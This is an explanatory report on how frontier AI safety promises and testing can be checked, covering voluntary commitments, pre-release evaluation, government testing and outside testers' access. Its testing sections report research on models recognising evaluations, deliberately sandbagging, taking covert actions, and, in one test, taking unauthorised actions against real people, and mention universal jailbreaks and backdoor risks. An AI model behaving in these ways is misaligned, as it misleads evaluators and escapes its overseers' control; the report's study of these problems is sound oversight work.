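# Checkable safety standards for frontier AI: testing before release, controlled access, security, incident reporting and audit

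## Why developers' own promises are hard to check

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A model's ability to find flaws in programs can also help criminals exploit them, and its explanation of how a virus works may help someone make the virus more dangerous. Developers have responded by publishing promises to test each model before release, limit who may use the riskiest ones, protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model) and report serious failures.

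A company makes a developer commitment and itself reports on whether it kept it. A standard is a written requirement that several companies share and that is precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a company met it. Developers have mostly published commitments so far. A company may keep all of its commitments and still have no way to prove it, which is a problem for both the company and the public.

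### One promise and five conditions

The best-known early promise to test for dangerous capabilities before release dates from July 2023, when seven American companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. In the first, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, for all major public releases. They would give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, tool use and the control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias.

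To check a developer's promise, an outsider needs a precise claim, a shared standard, evidence, a checker independent of the developer, and a consequence if the check fails.

A promise to test for dangerous capabilities before release is hard to check when its terms are vague. "Before release" could mean before the public launch or before the company's own staff begin to use the model. "Dangerous capabilities" could cover three subjects or thirty. The 2023 text also applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so on a literal reading, a company one step behind the leader did not have to test anything. A precise claim would name the model, the capabilities and the date.

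Even when a company's claims are precise, outsiders need a shared standard to judge whether its testing was good enough. Such a standard sets the kinds of test, the effort testers must put in and the result that counts as dangerous. A company could truthfully report that it gave a model a biology test on 3 March even if the questions were easy and the work took only an afternoon. The 2023 signatories had no such standard, and their text described safety testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry".

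As for evidence, the outsider would have to see the test records and also know that the tested model is the one now on sale. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked for that link at nine companies that sell access to their models over the internet. Seven publish numerical safety results and all nine label their model versions. None gives an outsider a way to trace an answer from the live service back to the evaluation of that exact model. (The finding concerns what outsiders can see. It leaves open how often companies actually swap one model for another.)

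Tests cannot verify some safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a test can show that a model has a skill, because the model displays it. But a model that conceals a hidden aim during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so a test cannot show in the same way that the aim is absent. They accept ordinary testing for narrower claims, such as bounds on bias. But a developer that tests for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to announce that the model lacks them, which is harder to verify.

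A company's own staff know its model best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. The model therefore needs to be checked by someone whose income does not depend on the result. That checker also needs access to the model, which the companies' terms of service can limit. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking outright or forbid competitive uses in terms broad enough to deter outside testers.

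A failed check needs a consequence, such as a delayed release, a lost contract or a fine. The 2023 commitments carried no penalty, and nobody was assigned to monitor them. California and the European Union have since written some of these duties into law.

### Five terms that are easy to confuse

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it, such as giving a model 200 virology questions and counting the correct answers. Verification checks whether one claim is true. For example, an outsider might inspect the server logs to confirm that the developer ran those 200 questions before the launch date. An audit is broader than verification. An independent team reads internal records, interviews staff and examines systems to decide whether the developer followed a standard or its own published policy.

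In certification, a certifying body confirms in writing that a product or organisation meets a named standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security. In accreditation, a higher body formally recognises that certifiers or auditors are themselves competent and impartial. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this for certifying bodies in Britain. Brundage and colleagues recommended in January 2026 that the organisations which evaluate AI set up an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI.

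When a developer announces that a model "passed its safety evaluations", it has reported an evaluation, but that doesn't mean anyone has verified the report or audited the company.

### From the White House to Seoul

Eight more companies signed the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple brought the total to sixteen in July 2024. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let a new British government institute, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided this access by late April 2024.

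The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more demanding text. The UK government announced sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They also accepted a version of the first condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But the text let companies change their approach as the science developed, provided they published their reasons. It also let them withhold commercially sensitive information.

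Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, which France hosted in February 2025. This document sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. By December 2025, METR counted twenty Seoul signatories, four of which had joined late, and twelve companies with published frameworks.

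A published safety framework is among the easiest things for an outsider to check, yet *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish one, including all three Chinese companies. They faced no penalty. Zhipu.ai, now Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July 2026. The newest promise is an accord on internal controls and independent audits, which six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026).

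### How well companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and used them to score all sixteen signatories on their public record up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only where its own publications showed that it had taken the action in question. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it lists fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had demonstrably red-teamed their models for all the risk areas in the commitment.

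A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a promise, which is weaker than finding that it had broken one. A company might guard its model weights very well and, for good reason, say nothing about it. Silence about red-teaming is harder to excuse, because the signatories had also promised to publish their red-teaming procedures. High scores need caution too. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so satisfied the promise by default. Two researchers working separately agreed on about 76% of the scores, and they traced much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

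Disclosure appears to have got worse since 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on how much they reveal about their data, models and users, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and newly included companies make the two averages hard to compare, but six companies that appeared in both editions all lost points. OpenAI lost 14 and Meta lost 29. Companies tended to publish evaluation results but little about their methods. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the model's training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had already seen the answers.

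The safety frameworks were meant to be more specific than the 2023 commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in sectors such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A typical weakness was the use of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

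This comparison sets a young industry against sectors with decades of practice, and one of the study's authors helped write the scheme from which the criteria derive. Comparing the companies with each other partly avoids these objections. A company that adopted all the best practices already in the twelve companies' frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse than its framework.

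A clear promise is of limited use if the company can rewrite it unnoticed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks and compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision. Changes counted as material if they altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or force. Across the eight revisions that came with such an account, the accounts gave no specific notice of 64% of the 392 material changes, and not even a vague hint of 30%. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one research threshold as substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates, while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

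The 64% figure probably overstates the problem for the industry as a whole because it leaves out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up text showing every edit. Language models also did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. When two other models recoded a sample of the changes, the rate in that sample fell from 58% to between 52% and 55%, too small a drop to change the overall finding.

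In the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators and concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Anyone can check this finding by comparing the companies' old and new frameworks. Zhu notes that Anthropic at least explained at length why it loosened its unilateral commitments. The grades, which ranged from a C+ for Anthropic to failing marks for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, deserve less weight because they are opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their weights openly.

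### What other industries did, and where AI differs

Finance had a similar problem. American listed companies have had to submit their accounts to outside auditors since the 1930s, but the accounting profession largely policed itself until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines auditors. A listed company's accounts now meet all five conditions reasonably well: specific figures, common accounting rules, records that auditors can inspect, an outside auditor, and penalties. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

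Stelling and colleagues also observe that in many sectors, independent scrutiny began only after major disasters. Aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices by learning from successive accidents. The researchers doubt that frontier AI can improve this way, since some of its potential harms, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon, could be global or irreversible.

AI systems also change faster than a company's annual accounts, which describe a year that is over. A developer can retrain a model already in use, rewrite its standing instructions or replace its safety filters at any time, and customers may see the same product name throughout. DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall record that the model behind the name has changed several times. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit conclusion about such a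 system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to state the conditions under which it expires.

Accountants disagree about how to value assets but still report in dollars, whereas AI safety has no common unit and no agreed level of acceptable risk. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they based their thresholds on words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

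## Testing a model before release

AI risk has no common unit of measurement, so each developer decides what to measure before releasing a model. Its staff start with a list of harms they fear, test the model and its safeguards, and give the results to the company's leaders, who decide whether to release it. Outsiders can see a little of nearly every step, but rarely enough to repeat the work.

### From a list of dangers to a decision

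Most of the safety frameworks in METR's survey list biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research among the risks to test for. These lists are public, but they do not show which other risks a company considered and dropped.

Staff then turn each risk into tests. They start from a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and where that person would get stuck without help, and write tests about those sticking points. For example, the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

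A model with expert knowledge might still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench, so some developers also run trials with people. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of the model without safeguards scored 63%. The developer usually decides which tests to use and how to mark them. Outsiders learn the name of a test and the score but rarely see the questions. This secrecy is reasonable because published questions end up in training data and some would help an attacker.

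A score also depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability: testers switch off its refusals, give it tools, vary the instructions and allow many attempts. Researchers at UK AISI showed how much this matters in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), for which they had seven models attack a simulated company network in a chain of 32 steps. They raised the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have reported a weaker model. (The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results say less about attacks on a well-guarded company.)

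The developer decides how much effort to spend on elicitation, and its reports often omit the budget or the number of attempts. Strong elicitation is also risky. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in July 2026, after UK AISI gave them internet access and turned off key safeguards for a test.

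A dangerous ability matters less if users cannot reach it, so testers also attack the safeguards, meaning the model's trained refusals and the filters on its inputs and outputs. They look above all for a universal jailbreak, a trick that works across a range of harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), UK AISI reported finding one in every system it tested. But the search was getting harder. It took experts about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The developer chooses who attacks its safeguards and for how long. Customers can try some attacks on the finished product, but the terms of service often discourage it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train away its refusals, so for these models the test of full ability matters most.

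The company then compares the results with the thresholds in its framework, most of which are stated in words. Under the framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a model has "High" capability in this area if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The company still has to decide which test score counts as meaningful help. Anthropic concluded from its results for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, so it released the model with stricter protections as a precaution. Outsiders can read a company's thresholds but often cannot find out which scores would meet them.

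Developers report their results in a system card or model card, and they choose what goes into it. The card usually appears on launch day, too late for outsiders to object before release. It can also come later, as when Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks afterwards.

The company also makes the final decision. At OpenAI, under the same 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The public sees the launch and perhaps a summary of the reasons, but not the recommendation, any dissent among the staff, or how many earlier versions of the model failed.

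### What 300 clean trials can prove

A model can pass an honest and careful test and still fail many times. Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is just under 1% and lower when p is higher. Statisticians call this value of about 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n after n trials without a failure, which here is 3/300, or 1%.

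If a model passes all 300 trials of a test, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses, though the true rate may be far lower, even zero. The test would also probably miss a rarer fault. A model that fails once in a thousand requests has a 74% chance of passing all 300 trials, and would then fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

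The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 requests are 30 attacks, each worded ten ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording of an attack, the testers have in effect run 30 trials and the bound is close to 10%. The calculation also assumes that the graders recognise every failure and that the released model is the one they tested.

A developer that publishes only its best test run may report no failures by luck. If ten successive versions of a model each have a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of them gets through 300 trials without a failure is about 40%.

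The assumption that fails most often is that test requests resemble real ones. Attackers keep trying until something works and then share it. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A bound from 300 ordinary requests is therefore little help in predicting whether a determined attacker will succeed. For this reason, the number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak can be a more useful measure than a refusal rate.

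### Why two results are hard to compare

Two companies can report the same score on the same test but have run it differently. One may have allowed its model a single attempt at each task, while the other may have counted a success if any of ten attempts worked. They may also have used different tools, graders or selections of questions. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which lets different testers run a test in the same way if they agree on the settings. No rule requires them to agree.

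The time testers are given also varies. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some of its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. In joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, the American and British institutes warned that they had worked for a limited time with finite resources. A short test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but when it finds none, readers need to know how long the testers looked.

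### Models that recognise a test

These measurements all assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. That has become doubtful because models can often tell the two apart. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asked models to say which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Models told tests from real use more easily in agentic tasks, where they act over many steps. Testers use these tasks to check for hacking and sabotage.

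A model that recognises a test will not necessarily act differently in it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), working at the evaluation group Apollo Research and at OpenAI, examined whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. They had trained two OpenAI models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, and in o3 the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the rate also fell when the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to say that the situation was a test, and rose when they removed that idea. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

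By 2026, models' awareness of being tested had begun to stop testers from reaching conclusions. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 records that Apollo Research saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. UK AISI met a similar problem when it replayed the scenario from its July 2026 test. It reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less often than the earlier one but stated more often that they were in a test. The attack rate alone cannot show whether the newer models are safer or better at recognising the scenario.

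A model may also sandbag, or deliberately score below its real ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues, many of them at UK AISI, had one team train some models to underperform and a second team try to distinguish them from models that were simply weaker. The second team could not reliably do so, even though it could study the models' internals as well as their answers. Because the first team trained its models to sandbag, the study does not measure how common sandbagging is in commercial models. It does show that a low score on a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high score.

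### A common form for reporting

If developers reported their tests in the same format, outsiders could at least judge which results to take seriously. The most detailed attempt at a common format is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio): A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports* (2025). They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge and skill, and includes examples of good reporting and a three-page template.

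Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat a test relates to, how many questions it contains and how graders marked the answers. The developer describes the model version it tested and how it elicited the model's capabilities, including any tools and whether safeguards were on. It reports the score with a measure of uncertainty, alongside a human group's score if there is one. It also explains how the results led to its conclusion and what result would have changed that conclusion. With these details, a reader could spot, for instance, that a company had ruled out a danger after giving the model one attempt per question with its refusals left on.

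STREAM is one of the few standards in this field that an outsider can apply today, because checking a system card against it doesn't require the company's help. But an outsider can check only whether the company has disclosed enough. A weak test would meet the standard if it were fully described, and a false report could too, since readers don't see the logs. No law requires developers to use STREAM. Similarly detailed templates for hacking tests, or for tests of a model's hidden aims, would have to deal with much longer and more varied tasks.

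### Government testers

Government bodies can check a developer's report by testing the model themselves. In the United States, CAISI's predecessor signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that under these agreements the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, receives major new models before and after their public release. The agreements covered only those two companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

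UK AISI tests models on the same voluntary basis and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describes the British arrangement as more institutionalised than the American one. Neither institute can stop a launch or require a company to hand over a model.

These bodies do not depend on the developer's sales for income, but the public benefits from their tests only if it learns the results. In September 2025, for example, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for comparable American models. CAISI may have stopped publishing such reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal story,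 based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carry out a new executive order.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed that order, number 14409, on June 2, 2026. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to build a classified set of benchmarks for the hacking ability of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Ability in biology or chemistry does not count toward that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

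The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", approved organisations that get the model early. The public launch may come later than this restricted release. An earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm.

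The order rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company may decline to take part or launch a model after a worrying result, and the order sets no penalty for either. In practice, companies may have less freedom. Levi and colleagues warn that those that stay out could be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' willingness to cooperate. Its analysts also see possible gaps in the process, since major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

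### A framework that only its participants can read

The White House said it met the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported, citing three sources, that the White House would show the framework's details only to participating companies.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. According to the reports Nolan gathered, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that neither term had a clear definition. The government asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the company's employees have limited access. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more likely to apply to the product on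 sale, but it leaves little time to fix a serious fault before the planned launch.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would leave out open models. Nolan observes that this would exclude the strong open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry Washington most. Some in the industry expect open-weight developers to benefit from fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

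Critics who disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to run the process openly. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A month later, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

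The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued them on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the executive branch of choosing which companies may release products, without any legal authority. That would go beyond the order, which disclaims any power to license, but outsiders cannot check whether the framework keeps to that limit.

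The government's first answer, in mid-September, was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the substance blacked out. The parties then agreed on a narrower request, but the government refused that too on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the refusal letter and its index of 30 records, which total 60 pages. One record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The framework was still secret when Bot Mutiny published its account on November 6, and the site had found no court ruling on the refusal.

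The administration's main reason for withholding the information is national security. It claims in its letter that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage". To withhold the framework, it also relies on a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and on the protection of internal government deliberations and legal advice. It withheld the names of trusted partners partly as confidential business information, because they come from customer lists that companies submitted.

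There are strong reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A developer could train a model on published tasks, and an adversary could learn which attacks the NSA considers within a model's reach. It is harder to see why everything in a seven-page framework should be secret, including who may take part, how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result. The government says it cannot release any part separately, and only a judge who reads the document could check that claim.

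The index lists 28 messages, sent between June 25 and September 17, telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. So the government was clearing partners five weeks before it completed the framework. The index cites only a draft executive order from May as legal authority for the process.

### Two proposals for strengthening the order

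In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. She proposes keeping the benchmarks classified but having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and experience with AI and computer security. Because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they use outside assessments to authorise cloud services for federal use.

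Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions an organisation performs. This would be the easier change to check, since anyone could compare the criteria with the list of partners if the government published the list too.

The research centres would add time and cost, which Liu considers manageable because they already work for the Defense Department. That relationship also limits their independence, since the NSA is part of the department that would appoint them. They could still catch a faulty benchmark or a badly set threshold if they had enough access to the models to run their own tests.

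## What outside testers are allowed to see

Outside testers' access to a model limits what they can conclude about it. A tester who can only send requests to the finished chatbot may find that it explains how to make a virus more dangerous. But if the chatbot refuses, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, was trained to withhold it, or had its answer blocked by a filter. To find out, the tester needs something only the developer can supply, such as a version without safeguards, access to the model's internals, or the company's own test records.

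*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into how deeply testers can examine the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. A company can give a lot of one and very little of another, so "external testers evaluated the model" can describe very different levels of access.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

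Testers with black-box access send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can prove that a model has a dangerous ability or that a jailbreak works, but not that an ability is absent. If the developer also provides a version without refusals and filters, testers can estimate what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

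Black-box access exposes the least, but a model's answers can still help someone copy it. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of requests and trains a second model on the replies. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have copied its models this way.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a 20% probability. Black-box testers would have to ask the question hundreds of times to estimate that figure well, but grey-box testers can read it after asking once. This gives them more precise scores and lets them notice abilities the model rarely shows. They still cannot inspect the whole model, and the extra information can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone could use log-probabilities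 to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

With white-box access, testers see everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while working on an input. They can also train the model further, so if they suspect that refusals are hiding an ability, they can train the refusals away and test again. They can search the activations for signs that the model recognises a test. But the failure to detect sandbagging in the study by Taylor and colleagues showed that white-box access does not settle every question about a model. Testers also cannot use it to verify claims about the company, because the weights hold no record of how many earlier versions failed a test or who approved the launch.

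White-box access poses the greatest risk of theft because it exposes the model's weights. Anyone who can change the weights could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own machines and letting testers run agreed analyses through an interface.

### Information and time

Many safety claims are about the company's tests and decisions, so testers need access to documents and employees as well as the model. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

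Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much such information can add. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording sounded more certain than the company was, though it was not false.

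Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports and existing standards, and describe testing periods ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. They write that testers generally get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A broken tool or a badly worded task can make a capable model score as low as a weak one, so testers need time to find the fault and run the test again. Longer tests take up the developer's staff time and can delay a launch.

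Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a longer engagement, in which METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It was studying how fast Anthropic's research was moving, so the engagement does not show that testers now get longer with a model before its release.

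The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but does not explain the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill the gap:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a significant jump in ability.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change, or where the decision to release depends on the test.

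They believe these levels match the wording of the code, but that is their reading, not the EU's. A company would also have to judge the size of its model's jump without yet knowing what the outside testers would find.

### RUSI's framework for secure access

Developers often cite security when they limit access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to work out which security concerns apply to which kind of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper drew on 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, and on three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants and other specialists then reviewed the drafts. The framework covers closed models and private or academic testers, but not open-weight models or government regulators.

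Its core is the Access–Risk Matrix, a grid with eight kinds of access down the side and eight risks across the top. (The text elsewhere counts six or seven kinds of access.) A risk is "high" where the access is a main means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it. It is "medium" where the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" where it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

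| What the tester can do | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read outputs | medium | n/a | high | low | medium |
| Read the model's internals | high | n/a | medium | high | medium |
| Change the model's internals | medium | high | high | medium | medium |
| See evaluation data and results | n/a | low | medium | high | medium |

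Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall. A tester's notes can be sensitive too, as the row for evaluation results indicates, because a list of successful jailbreaks is useful to anyone who wants to repeat them.

The cell for queries and stolen credentials is rated medium. The risk is that a tester's login leaks because someone shared it or guarded it badly. METR (2026), a leading tester, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a code that lets a program use a model, in March and had run up substantial charges. The damage was limited because the key gave access only to public models. A key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more valuable, and the thief's requests might have passed for testing. A single rating for all queries doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

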